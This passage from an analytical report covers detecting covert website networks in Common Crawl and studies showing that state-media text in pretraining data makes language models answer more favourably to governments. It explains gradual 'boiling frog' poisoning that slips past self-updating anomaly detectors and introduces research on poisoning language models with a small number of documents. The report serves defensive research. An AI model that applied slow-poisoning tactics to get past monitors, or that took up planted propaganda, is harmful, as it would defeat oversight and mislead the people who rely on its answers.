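where *m* is the number of sampled pages per domain and ρ measures how alike pages on one domain are, from 0 for no more alike than any other pages to 1 for identical. Here ρ is 1. If the analyst picks 1,000 domains and takes five pages from each, the variance is five times as large, and the 5,000 pages give no more information about the group's share than 1,000 independent ones. The standard error rises to 0.44 points, and the expected path crosses the threshold on the ninth crawl, when the share is 2.9%.

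An analyst who overlooked this and kept using 0.2 points would still expect an alarm on the fifth crawl. But the test would also raise a false alarm about every 20 crawls instead of every 930.

Sampling pages individually from the whole snapshot avoids that problem, but whole sites still enter and leave the crawl between snapshots. Suppose the group has 20 domains of equal size, each with an 80% chance of appearing in a given snapshot. Its share would then vary by about 0.22 points from crawl to crawl even if the analyst counted every page, which is as much noise as the sampling adds.

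Measuring the noise is safer than calculating it from the number of pages. The analyst can compute the group's share in each snapshot of a quiet period and use the spread of those values as the standard error, which then includes both effects. The same data would show whether a high value in one crawl tends to be followed by a high value in the next. This pattern is likely because many of the same domains return each month, and it makes the false alarm rate higher than the standard figures.

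### The boiling-frog problem

Many monitoring systems automatically update their baseline for what is normal, because what they monitor changes over time. An attacker can exploit this by making changes slowly. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) calls this a "Boiling Frog" attack, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats up gradually.

One study examined a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic on an internet backbone network and flagged departures from it. Each week, the detector retrained on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged. The simulated attacker wanted to flood a victim with traffic unnoticed, and prepared by sending slowly increasing amounts of junk traffic along the same route.

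Before any poisoning, the detector missed about 4% of the floods. When the attacker raised the average traffic on the targeted links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. On the slower schedules, it discarded only about 5% of the junk traffic each week and trained on the rest.

Three weekly rises of 5% compound to about 16%. The attacker needed a rise of about 18% to reach the same 50% within a single week. The slow attack therefore needed almost as large a total rise, but each week's traffic looked close to normal compared with the week before.

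Rubinstein and colleagues used synthetic traffic for the slow attack because real traffic drifted too much over six months for the detector to work reliably from one week to the next. They attributed this to the detector being unable to tell harmless drift from poisoning, a problem that also applies to the web.

Gradual poisoning does not always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on detectors for industrial control systems. Two poisoning algorithms succeeded in a simple setting. But when the detectors checked many overlapping stretches of the signal, there was one tested position where neither algorithm could hide a significant attack.

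A detector that compares topic shares with a recent average is vulnerable to slow rises, and using CUSUM does not fix this. If the inputs to CUSUM are the differences between successive crawls, each difference adds 0.36 and the allowance subtracts 0.5, so the total stays at zero on the expected path. If the reference is the mean of the previous three crawls, the alarm comes on the fifteenth crawl, when the share is already 3.5%.

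Rubinstein and colleagues defended their detector by replacing its measure of variation with one based on medians, which a few extreme values cannot shift far. This greatly reduced the effect of poisoning. Medians would not help with a steadily rising share, because no single crawl is extreme. The median of the last three crawls is the middle one, which is 0.2 points below the current share, as is the mean.

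### A fixed reference period

An analyst can detect such a rise by comparing each new snapshot with a reference period, a set of earlier snapshots chosen once and not updated automatically. However slowly a group grows, the gap between its current size and its size in that period keeps widening. The period should end before the suspected activity began. If the group was already publishing during it, the test can detect only later growth.

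A less strict approach lets the reference change, with human oversight. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide to anomaly detection, advises freezing updates when drift looks abnormal and requiring an analyst's approval for large changes. It suggests an alert when an important feature changes by more than 20%. In the example, this alert works only if the analyst measures the change from the original reference, because the share never rises by more than 5% from one crawl to the next. The share passes 2.4%, a 20% rise from the original, around the fourth crawl.

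With a fixed reference, legitimate drift also raises alarms. Suppose the group publishes nothing new, but newspapers that supply 20% of the pages on the subject block the crawler. The group's share rises from 2% to 2.5%, the same level it reached by the fifth crawl through real growth. If the newspapers leave in equal steps over five crawls, CUSUM's expected path crosses the threshold on the sixth. The share did rise, so the test has worked correctly, but there is no campaign.

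Such alarms become more common as the reference period gets older. Given the steady drift that Thomas and colleagues measured, a monitor with a 2013 reference would eventually raise alarms about nearly everything. The analyst needs to replace the reference from time to time, ideally only after finding a documented reason for the change in the data, such as a new crawl policy or a large publisher's opt-out. Running the old reference alongside the new one for a while makes a slow campaign harder to miss during the switch.

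An alarm also has to arrive before the damage. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) applied gradual disturbances to the sensors of simulated robots. Below a certain strength, the detectors never raised an alarm. At moderate strength, a hopping robot fell over within about 30 steps, while its detector needed about 50 steps of data to raise an alarm. Similarly, a corpus builder who takes the fourth crawl in the example and starts pretraining would get the alarm a month too late. The builder could still rerun the test on the final data with a lower threshold, accepting a higher risk of a false alarm in that one careful check.

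### Comparison series

A comparison series tracks something that the same crawler changes should affect but the suspected campaign should not. It can remove many of the false alarms that a fixed reference produces.

To tell whether the group added pages or other sites left, the analyst in the example could pick unrelated small sites that together supply 10% of the pages on the subject, and track the ratio of the group's share to the share of these comparison sites. The ratio starts at 0.2. If newspapers with 20% of the pages leave, the group rises to 2.5% and the comparison sites to 12.5%, so the ratio stays at 0.2. If the group instead reaches 2.5% by adding pages, the comparison sites fall to 9.95% and the ratio rises to about 0.25.

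This protection delays detection by about a month, because the comparison sites' share also contains sampling error. When the analyst runs CUSUM on the logarithm of the ratio, the expected path crosses the threshold on the sixth crawl instead of the fifth. The delay is a small drawback compared with mistaking another kind of change for a campaign.

The choice of comparison depends on which change the analyst wants to remove:

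- **Similar topics** in the same language reveal changes to how much of that language the crawler fetches. They miss changes that affect one subject's publishers more than another's.
- **The same topic in other languages** reveals a worldwide rise in interest, such as after the outbreak of a war. It is a poor choice for a network that translates its articles, because the network would be growing in both series and part of its growth would cancel out.
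- **Similar sites** reveal changes in crawl policy. They should have similar link ranks and domain endings, and a similar approach to blocking crawlers.

The faulty exclusion list of 2022 and 2023, which removed .com.ua sites but not .ru ones, shows why the comparison sites should match the group being studied. Comparing a group of Russian sites with Ukrainian commercial ones would have exaggerated the false rise. Other .ru sites on the same subject would have gained share by about the same factor as the group, so the group's ratio to them would have stayed steady.

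The analyst can test candidate comparison series on the reference period, when a good one should rise and fall with the group's share. If almost every series changes at once, as would have happened when the crawl expanded in 2017, the cause is more likely to be the crawler than any publisher.

### Watching thousands of series

A serious monitor would follow far more than one series. Tracking 50 contested subjects in 20 languages, with ten groups of sites in each language, would require 10,000. If each series raises a false alarm once in 930 crawls on average, the monitor will produce about 11 false alarms per crawl, or roughly 130 a year. A small team could investigate 11 alarms a month but could easily overlook a single real campaign among them.

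Raising the threshold is an effective first step. If errors follow the normal distribution, a threshold of about 9.8 reduces false alarms to one a year across all 10,000 series. The example's expected path would cross it on the seventh crawl instead of the fifth. In practice, false alarms would fall by less, because their rate at such a high threshold depends on how often extreme errors occur. These errors are more common than the normal distribution predicts because whole sites appear and vanish.

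Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. An analyst may accept ten false reports among a hundred but not ten among eleven. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that this goal conflicts with the usual way of running such tests. Even if no series has changed, a test with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm. An analyst who waits for that alarm and reports it has a false discovery rate of 100%, even if the wait averages 10,000 observations.

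One solution is to let the limit on the false discovery rate grow in proportion to the expected number of crawls monitored. An analyst who plans to monitor 60 crawls and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% sets the limit at 0.1/60, or 1/600, per crawl. Each series receives a score, such as the exponential of its CUSUM total, that averages no more than the number of crawls monitored if nothing has changed.

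The method then ranks the scores. If only one of 10,000 series stands out, its score must reach 10,000 × 600, or 6 million, which is a CUSUM total of 15.6. If ten stand out together, each must reach only a tenth of that score, or a total of 13.3. The example would reach the first threshold on the ninth crawl and the second on the eighth. The guarantee therefore delays detection by three or four months compared with testing one series alone.

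The method allows the series to depend on each other, as shares of the same subject do because they must add up to one. However, each score has to remain valid when the analyst can see all the other series. Domains also appear and disappear. Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe a closely related method by Lee and colleagues that handles this by letting series join and leave.

False-discovery control does not protect against a change in the crawler. If Common Crawl changes its policy and 3,000 topic shares move as a result, those 3,000 discoveries are statistically true. The comparison series have to remove such changes before the scores are ranked.

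These researchers tested their methods on network traffic, industrial signals, simulated robots and artificial data, but not on crawl snapshots. A researcher could test the methods on old snapshots by adding pages from an invented group to several years of archived data at a known rate, then counting how many crawls pass before the alarm and how many real groups the monitor flags by mistake.

Combining series can reveal a rise sooner than testing them separately. Suppose a network publishes in forty languages and gains only 0.1 standard errors per crawl in each. The expected CUSUM path for any one language crosses a threshold of 5 on the fifteenth crawl. If the errors are independent, adding the forty measurements and dividing by √40 gives a combined measurement with the same noise but a rise of 0.63 standard errors per crawl. Its expected path crosses the threshold on the fifth crawl. The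 analyst can combine the series only after working out which sites in the forty languages belong to the same network.

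## How can coordination be told apart from ordinary growth?

A CUSUM alarm shows that a group of sites has grown, but not that one operator runs them. Forty unrelated newspapers may all expand their coverage of a war in the same months, and a test that adds up their shares would treat them like forty sites in one network. To tell these cases apart, an analyst can examine what the sites publish and when, how they link to each other, and which servers, designs and accounts they use. Honest publishers also produce patterns of all these kinds, so the strength of the evidence depends on how unusual a pattern is.

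### Copied text

Identical articles on many domains are the easiest sign to look for, but comparing every pair takes too long because a million articles form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash, a standard shortcut, estimates the overlap score that corpus builders use to find near-copies. It turns every run of words in an article into a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest. The chance that two articles have the same smallest number equals their overlap. Repeating the process with 100 different numbering rules reduces each article to 100 numbers, and the fraction that match between two articles estimates their overlap.

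A program can split these numbers into 20 groups of five and compare two articles only if all five numbers match in at least one group. It will compare almost every pair that overlaps by 80%, but only about 5% of pairs that overlap by 30%.

*Infini-News* (2026), a searchable archive of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, keeps duplicates so that researchers can trace the same wording across outlets. It describes identical text as a sign of covert coordination and as a way to measure how widely news agencies' stories circulate. Agencies such as Reuters sell the same article to many newspapers, and a newspaper chain may print one article in all its papers.

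Researchers often find copied text after something else has drawn their attention to a group. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) began with accounts on X that behaved alike during the US election debate in May 2024. The accounts promoted six mock news outlets, four of which turned out to publish identical content.

The useful question is whether two sites share more than their size and the popularity of the articles would predict. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, developed a test of this kind for social media accounts. An item that *n* out of *N* accounts have shared gets the weight

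ln(1 + *N*/*n*)

Applied to 1,000 websites, the formula gives a weight of 1.1 to an agency story that appears on 500 of them and 5.5 to an article that appears on only four. To compare two sites, the similarity calculation multiplies their weights for each item they share, so the rare article counts about 25 times as much as the agency story.

The test also shuffles the data many times, randomly reassigning who shared what while preserving each account's level of activity and each item's popularity. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the shuffled comparisons were as similar for the less active pair, but more than 90% were for the busier pair, so the busier pair's similarity was not evidence of coordination. A fixed threshold would have treated both pairs the same way. Large news sites that subscribe to the same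 agencies would probably cause the same problem.

Silva and colleagues tested several versions of the method on nine operations that a platform had already identified. They measured how often a random account from an operation ranked as more suspicious than a random ordinary account, where guessing would score 0.5. The best version averaged about 0.75. It separated the accounts almost perfectly for a Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34 for an Iranian one, so ordinary accounts usually ranked as more suspicious than the Iranian operation's accounts. The method could work on domains and articles, but this test covered only Twitter accounts.

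### Translated copies and shared stories

MinHash and other methods that compare wording miss translations. Programs that compare meaning can find them, but shared meaning is weaker evidence of coordination than shared wording, because many outlets cover the same events.

Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2023), in *Specious Sites*, grouped 1.9 million English articles from 1,334 unreliable news sites by meaning. They cut the articles into passages of up to 100 words and matched passages above a similarity threshold. Two experts checked a sample of pairs at that threshold and found that about 96% concerned the same story. The largest of the 52,036 stories, about fighting in Ukraine, appeared on 378 sites. The British tabloid Daily Express had the most articles on it (626), followed by the pro-Russian site South Front (523). Heavy coverage of the same war does not show that the two sites share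 an operator.

Translation mistakes are more distinctive. VIGINUM found that a French article on the Pravda network referred to a female minister as a man, and that some videos on the network's French and German accounts still had Russian titles. If two sites contain the same odd translation, they probably used the same source text and the same translation program. But two unconnected people could do that, since anyone can use the popular programs. International broadcasters also publish the same report in dozens of languages, under their own names.

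### Hosting, registration and page templates

Running many sites is cheaper if they share servers, page designs and accounts. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues tested whether such technical traces can be used to identify disinformation sites in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features* (2020). They trained a classifier on 33 features of about 550 disinformation sites, 550 news sites and 550 others. Disinformation sites more often used cheap domain sellers, mass-market hosting and new domain endings such as .news. News sites tended to have older domains with expiry dates far in the future.

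Several of these traces also link unrelated or legitimate sites:

- **Security certificates.** One certificate can cover many domains. Newspaper groups use this for their subsidiaries, and cheap hosting companies put unrelated customers on one certificate.
- **Server addresses.** A shared address may mean one owner, or only one budget hosting company.
- **Page templates.** Thousands of unrelated sites use the same WordPress theme. A design that appears nowhere else is much better evidence.
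- **Registration times.** The Pravda network's developer registered domains in bursts, but a media company or domain dealer that buys in bulk would leave the same pattern.
- **Analytics accounts.** A site owner puts an account number in each page to count visitors. The same number on two sites usually means that someone manages both, though a web agency may use one account for several clients.

Google Analytics account numbers can help find networks because they can connect two sites. Hounsel and colleagues found that the numbers did not improve their classifier, but it had to predict whether a site was honest, which account numbers don't show.

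### Timing and links

In *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) used the order in which news sites published stories to look for hidden relationships between the sites. They collected 29 million articles from 4,076 sites over 18 months and identified about 146,000 stories. They then used an algorithm called NETINF to search for the pattern of copying that best explained the publication dates. This search revealed a group of right-leaning sites that presented themselves as local news outlets and were all run by one company, Metric Media.

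The same analysis listed the Daily Mail among the sites that others most often took stories from, which only means it is widely followed. NETINF also assumes that each site got a story from exactly one other site in the data. If two newspapers print the same agency report a day apart, the algorithm may infer that one copied the other, even though neither editor had seen the other paper.

Regular timing can reveal automation. Over almost three months, VIGINUM never saw the French Pravda channel on Telegram publish more than nine posts in an hour, and the English channel did so only twice. The shared limit suggests that both used the same software settings. Many ordinary publishers also schedule their posts, so such timing is better evidence of automation than of a common owner.

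Links between sites are similarly ambiguous. Members of a network may link to each other to raise their search rankings, but newspaper chains also link to their sister titles at the foot of every page. New links are also common. In early comparisons of web graphs from late 2024, *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 40% of the domains present in two successive months had gained outgoing links.

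### CrediBench

CrediBench is the largest attempt so far to use links and text together to judge websites. Kondrup and colleagues used Common Crawl's December 2024 data to build a graph of links from one domain to another. The raw graph had 132.5 million domains, more than half of which had only one link. The team removed every domain with three or fewer links, which left 45 million domains (about a third) and just over 1 billion links (about 90%). A new site that hardly anyone links to would therefore be missing from the graph.

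The labels come from an earlier collection that combines six expert ratings of about 11,500 domains into a score from 0 to 1. For example, the Canadian broadcaster CTV's news site scores 0.92, Fox News 0.53 and the conspiracy site Natural News 0. To represent each domain's text, the team merged the domain's three longest and three shortest pages and used a language model to turn the result into a list of numbers.

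They then trained graph neural networks, which give each domain a list of numbers and repeatedly combine it with the lists of linked domains. After three rounds, a domain's numbers reflect sites up to three links away. The best of these networks used only links and had an average error of 0.129 from the true score, compared with 0.137 for a model that used only text and 0.167 for guessing the average score every time. In a later version, *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) combined links, text and changes over time, and reduced the average error to 0.107.

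The later version also includes the simpler task of classifying a domain as credible or not, with 662,575 labelled domains. According to CrediNet's *CrediBench Leaderboard*, text alone gave 63.2% accuracy, links alone 68.9%, and the two together 83.6%. Giving the same answer every time would score 53.0%. The abstract of the 2026 paper gives a best figure of 85%.

These results may not apply to propaganda, because most of the domains labelled unreliable are phishing or malware sites, which may be easier or harder to recognise than a propaganda site that looks like a newspaper. The score also measures credibility, not coordination, so a lone conspiracy theorist's blog and a site in a large network could both score 0.1. A Chinese-run site filled with articles copied from real local newspapers might score well.

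### Why most flags can be wrong

An accuracy of 84% sounds high, but it can still produce mostly false alarms when unreliable sites are rare. Suppose that 1% of domains are unreliable and that the classifier makes the same share of errors on both kinds, about 16%. Out of 10,000 domains:

- 100 are unreliable, and the classifier flags 84 of them.
- 9,900 are reliable, and the classifier wrongly flags 1,584 of them.

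The share of flagged domains that are really unreliable is therefore

84 / (84 + 1,584) ≈ 5%

At the same rates, the classifier would flag about 5.5 million of the 33 million registered domains in a recent Common Crawl snapshot. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 16% to about 0.85% for half the flags to be correct.

Hounsel and colleagues ran into this problem. On their curated data, where the three classes were equally large, their classifier separated disinformation sites from the rest with a score of 0.95, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. They then ran it on 1,326,151 websites over five days and checked 100 of the sites it labelled as disinformation, and only 5% of those labels were right. The researchers still thought the system was usable, because a person could discard the false alarms quickly and they had found two disinformation sites in the pilot that nobody had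 publicly reported.

The drop probably had another cause besides rarity. About two-thirds of the disinformation sites in the training data were no longer active, while all the news sites were still active. The classifier may have learned to recognise the reconstructed records of dead websites, which would not help it detect new disinformation sites.

This kind of check is more useful after an alarm has narrowed the search. If one in five groups that trigger a growth alarm were coordinated, and a test for coordination had the same 16% error rates, about 57% of the groups the test flags would be coordinated.

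Combining independent pieces of evidence also helps. A positive result from such a test multiplies the odds by 0.84/0.16, or 5.25. From a starting probability of 1%, two positive results raise it to about 22%, and three to about 59%. But the calculation fails if the results have a common cause. If a web developer gives every customer the same template, server and analytics account, an analyst who counts these as three separate signs will be far too confident that the customers are working together. Silva and colleagues likewise warn that their combined scores are not true probabilities, because the indicators depend on each other.

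### Domains with no reputation yet

A new site has few links and no expert rating, so methods like CrediBench's have little evidence to use. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) judges domains by their articles instead. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, assessed each article with the site's identity withheld. It checked the facts against Google search results and looked for political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines.

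The method gives recent articles more weight. An article published *d* years before the site's newest one has a weight of 1/(*d* + 1), so one from the same year counts fully and one from nine years earlier counts a tenth as much. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no rules, then rates the whole domain's credibility as low, medium or high.

Eldifrawi and colleagues tested the method on 60 domains, half of them new, whose articles had all appeared after Llama 3.3's release. It rated 92% of the domains correctly. GPT-5.5, which had to rely on information about the sites from its training, rated about 56% correctly.

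The method made errors when a site had few articles. For one site with five articles, the single recent one carried 71% of the weight, and the model misjudged it. The dataset's only Fox News article was neutral and factual, so the method rated the whole site as highly credible. An analysis of errors in one part of the data found none among domains with eight or more articles. Content farms publish far more than that, so this limit would rarely matter for them.

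Other limits matter more for detecting networks. The test covered only English articles. It also used equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-credibility sites, but unreliable sites are much rarer in a real crawl, so a much larger share of the flags would be wrong there. The fact-checking step could fail on a subject with few reliable pages, because a search might return the network's own articles as evidence. The many Pravda sites that carry harmless local news could also earn good ratings even though they belong to the network.

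### Coordinated, deceptive or state-directed

Showing that one operator runs a group of sites doesn't show that the operator hides this, or that a government is behind it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence:

- **The sites are coordinated.** Several unusual and independent similarities can establish this. It is all an analyst needs in order to add up a network's growth across forty languages, but it is also true of any newspaper chain.
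- **They deceive readers about who runs them.** This requires false or concealed ownership, such as an invented local newspaper. A missing owner's name is weak evidence, because many ordinary site owners use services that keep their registration details private.
- **A state directs them.** This requires evidence of orders, payments or control. Content that favours a government is not enough, since sympathisers and advertising businesses can copy state media without instructions.

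State direction and deception about the operator don't always occur together. RT is openly state-run, and Clock Tower X disclosed its work for Israel in a public filing. Metric Media's sites looked like independent local outlets, but Hanley and colleagues linked them to a company, not a government.

VIGINUM's investigation of the Pravda network, which it calls Portal Kombat, relied on different evidence for each claim. VIGINUM started with one site, pravda-fr.com, and used its technical features to find the other four Pravda sites. Their design resembled that of sites aimed at Ukrainian cities. VIGINUM searched for the letters "ZOV", an unusual label in those sites' code, and found 41 sites on just three server addresses.

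Those addresses were close together, so VIGINUM tried all 255 addresses in the same range and found pravda-fr.com on one of them. Sharing a range would be weak evidence by itself, because this one belonged to Reg.ru, a commercial hosting company with many customers. But the two groups also had the same browser icon and nearly the same design. VIGINUM concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that they were part of one infrastructure, and further searches from the server addresses led to the other 147 sites.

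Archived pages then connected the network to the web developer TigerWeb. VIGINUM also found that the word "Luhansk" on TigerWeb's website linked to a page about lugansk-news.ru, one of the network's sites. DFRLab independently confirmed the connection. It found TigerWeb's logo on old copies of two of the sites, and a review in the name of crimea-news.com from a client who had ordered "a news aggregator of Crimea".

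The evidence of concealment is weaker. TigerWeb's logo appears on the sites it built for ordinary businesses but has disappeared from the news sites, and its list of past projects omits them. However, some of the older news sites carried articles promoting TigerWeb's services, which would be odd if the company was trying to hide its role. VIGINUM said only that the company may have wished to conceal this work and its clients.

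The evidence of state direction is weaker still. TigerWeb's founder had worked in 2015 and 2016 for an enterprise under Crimea's information ministry. The Pravda sites had republished articles by a writer for Inforos, the network that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence. Both networks also created few new sites between the end of 2013 and late 2018, but VIGINUM attributed TigerWeb's pause to the founder being busy with that job and then with starting the company. If so, the matching dates are weak evidence of a common client.

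VIGINUM therefore left the client unidentified. It still classified the network as foreign digital interference, citing the network's aims and methods and the involvement of at least one Russian actor. In 2025 the European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder for operating the network, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). Both decisions concern who ran the sites and what the sites did, and neither names the person or agency that ordered the operation.

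## Does training on such text change answers to contested geopolitical questions?

Knowing who runs a network of sites doesn't show whether its text has changed any model. The most thorough attempt to answer that question is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in *Nature* in May. The studies examine governments' ordinary control over the press in their own languages, rather than a covert network like Pravda. They focus mainly on China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some of the news that newspapers print.

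### State text in a training corpus

The team began with CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that combines five older collections of web text and holds 189.5 million documents in Chinese. They compared each document with two sets of known state text: scripted news articles, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Party's official study app. They cut the documents into overlapping runs of five words and measured how similar the runs were. If no run occurs twice in the same document, the measure is

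similarity = shared runs / √(runs in document A × runs in document B)

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match, so two articles with 400 runs each had to share at least 80. A pair that shared exactly 80 would score only 0.11 on the measure that corpus builders use to find near-copies, where the usual threshold is about 0.8. The method therefore also catches pages that quote or rework a state article.

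The companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* lists 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. That is 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. The share is much higher on political subjects, peaking at 24% among documents that mention the plenums of the Party's Central Committee.

Most of this text probably came from sites that state media do not own. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb2 by web address and found that state outlets' own sites supplied only 0.2% of its Chinese pages. The eightfold gap between the two corpora is hard to explain by their different filters alone. The likely cause is that the same phrasing passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary text, as Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the Nature paper, described in Princeton SPIA's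 *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

Commercial laboratories may have filtered such text out, and their training data is secret, so Waight and colleagues tested five GPT and Claude models for traces of it. They chose 1,000 phrases distinctive of state text and 1,000 from general Chinese web pages, gave each model the first half of a phrase and asked it to continue. A continuation could have some characters wrong and still count as a match if it was close enough to the original. The models completed 3–10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases.

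Newer models complete more of the phrases, but a change in method may explain part of the rise. According to the companion page *Memorization Evidence*, the team let the newer models write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and told them to continue without comment. As with DFRLab's RT article, a completed phrase doesn't show which site supplied the wording. It also doesn't show whether the text changed the model's answers about politics.

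### What further training did to one model

To test for an effect, the team continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, on extra text. One version got scripted state articles, another got other articles from state-controlled media, and a third got general web text from CulturaX. The team then asked political questions and compared each version's answers with those of a Llama 2 with no extra pretraining. If the extra text made no difference, each version would give the more pro-government answer half the time.

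After further training on 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons on questions about China asked in Chinese. The researchers give an example in their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model agreed that it was, but after the extra training it answered that China is a democratic country.

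The comparison between the three kinds of text is the best causal evidence in the paper, because the models started out the same and differed in what they were trained on next. The companion page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three kinds made answers more favourable, and scripted articles did so most. So the content of the scripted articles contributed to the effect, beyond the effect of training on more text.

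The general web text was not a neutral control, though. If 1.64% of it matched state articles, 6,400 documents would include about 105 matches, along with many pages written under the same censorship. Media control may have caused part of the shift in that version too.

The 80% figure measures how often one answer was more favourable than the other, not how much more favourable it was. A model whose answers became slightly more favourable on every question would score higher than one that reversed its position on a third of the questions and stayed the same on the rest.

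Further training also differs from pretraining from scratch. The 6,400 documents came last and were not mixed with other text, whereas in an ordinary corpus they would be scattered among billions of other pages. The researchers acknowledge in Good Authority that recently added documents influence a model more, so this result needs caution. A direct test would train one model from scratch with the state text and another without it, but none of the six studies did this. Llama 2 is also small and old by current standards.

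The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese, such as Japanese. It was weaker in English than in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, they would therefore probably describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in Chinese and English

Two of the studies tested this prediction, one with the researchers' own questions and the other with real users' questions. Nine human raters judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons, without knowing which language each answer came from.

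The team also used models as judges. According to Fortune (2026), the Chinese answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. In the main analysis, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, so two of the four models rated their own answers. The human ratings don't have this weakness.

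Those models are now obsolete, so the team repeated the audit on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. *Model Audit*, the companion page for this test, describes a panel of six judge models and 828 questions about six countries. Every model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. The team left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions, so their results cover a narrower set of subjects.

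DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap between languages, with the Chinese answer winning 59% of the time on China, because its English answers also praised the Chinese system. *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares different models' answers within one language, puts DeepSeek's odds of giving the more pro-China answer at about 40 times those of the average model. A small gap can therefore hide a strong bias in both languages, so the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much state text a model has absorbed.

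### Thirty-seven countries

The last study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, since a government there can influence much of what people publish in that language. They put 6,051 questions about these countries' politics to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, in each country's main language and in English, and compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

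In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference, and in some the national-language answers were slightly less favourable. The 37 countries did not include China, so China alone cannot explain the pattern. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the relationship also holds in newer models.

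This is a correlation, as the paper's abstract states. Countries that differ in press freedom also differ in many other ways, and the study did not change any of these factors.

### Which rival explanations remain

The design controls for translation better than for the other explanations. A judge needs both answers in one language, so the team translated the Chinese answers into English and the English answers into Chinese. In the 37-country audit, they averaged the judgments from both directions. If judges preferred translated text, that preference would favour the national-language answer in one direction and the English answer in the other, and would roughly cancel out. Averaging does not remove differences in the questions, because an institution's name may sound warmer in one language than in its translation. The Llama experiment avoids this problem because both models answered the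 same questions in the same language.

**Culture** is harder to exclude. People may write more respectfully about leaders in some languages, whatever their government does. The results from free countries rule out the simplest version of this explanation, that people flatter their own country in every language, but deference could still happen to be more common where the press is less free. Languages in those countries may also have less text online, and a model trained on less text about a subject could rely more on official descriptions.

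Later training remains a serious alternative explanation for the commercial models' answers. After pretraining, companies train their chatbots to be helpful, cautious or balanced. If they do most of this training in English, it could make the English answers more critical and leave the Chinese ones closer to the raw web text. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), in Harvard's Misinformation Review, called for methods to separate bias caused by such guardrails from bias caused by data. Comparing finished chatbots cannot separate the two while companies disclose neither the data nor the later training.

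The Llama experiment shows that training on state text can change a model's answers, and the audits show that commercial models behave as they would if this had happened to them. The researchers argue that the six studies support each other, although none would prove the claim alone. That seems fair, but it is still an inference that state text changed the commercial models' answers, and the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

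### An old and mostly open influence

These findings are not evidence about covert campaigns. The newest of the five collections in CulturaX dates from January 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT's release, so almost none of the text can have been written for chatbots. The researchers had no evidence that governments had tried to influence language models. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers regard the effect as a by-product of how companies train models, but fear that states might exploit it deliberately.

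The Chinese case is also much larger. CulturaX has nearly 80 times as many matching Chinese documents as the 40,000 pages that Common Crawl had archived from the English Pravda site by November 2025. The Chinese text accumulated for years through thousands of ordinary publishers. Censorship also removed much of what would have contradicted it, which someone who opens a few hundred websites cannot do.

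In small languages, open state media can make up a large share of the available text. Li and colleagues found that state outlets supplied 17.8% of Uyghur, 8.3% of Turkmen and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in FineWeb2. These figures combine the outlets of different governments, and the study counts US-funded broadcasters such as Radio Free Asia as state media.

Their English data also show how overt, editorially controlled state media can gain share without a campaign. These outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, when independent public broadcasters started to drop out of the crawl and controlled outlets mostly stayed. But state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The study applied 2025 labels to every year, which counted Voice of America as controlled.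 With 2022 labels, the controlled share of state media pages rose from 33% to 82%.

### What the 250-document result means

In its warning about Pravda, DFRLab cited the 250-document experiment from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The paper was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

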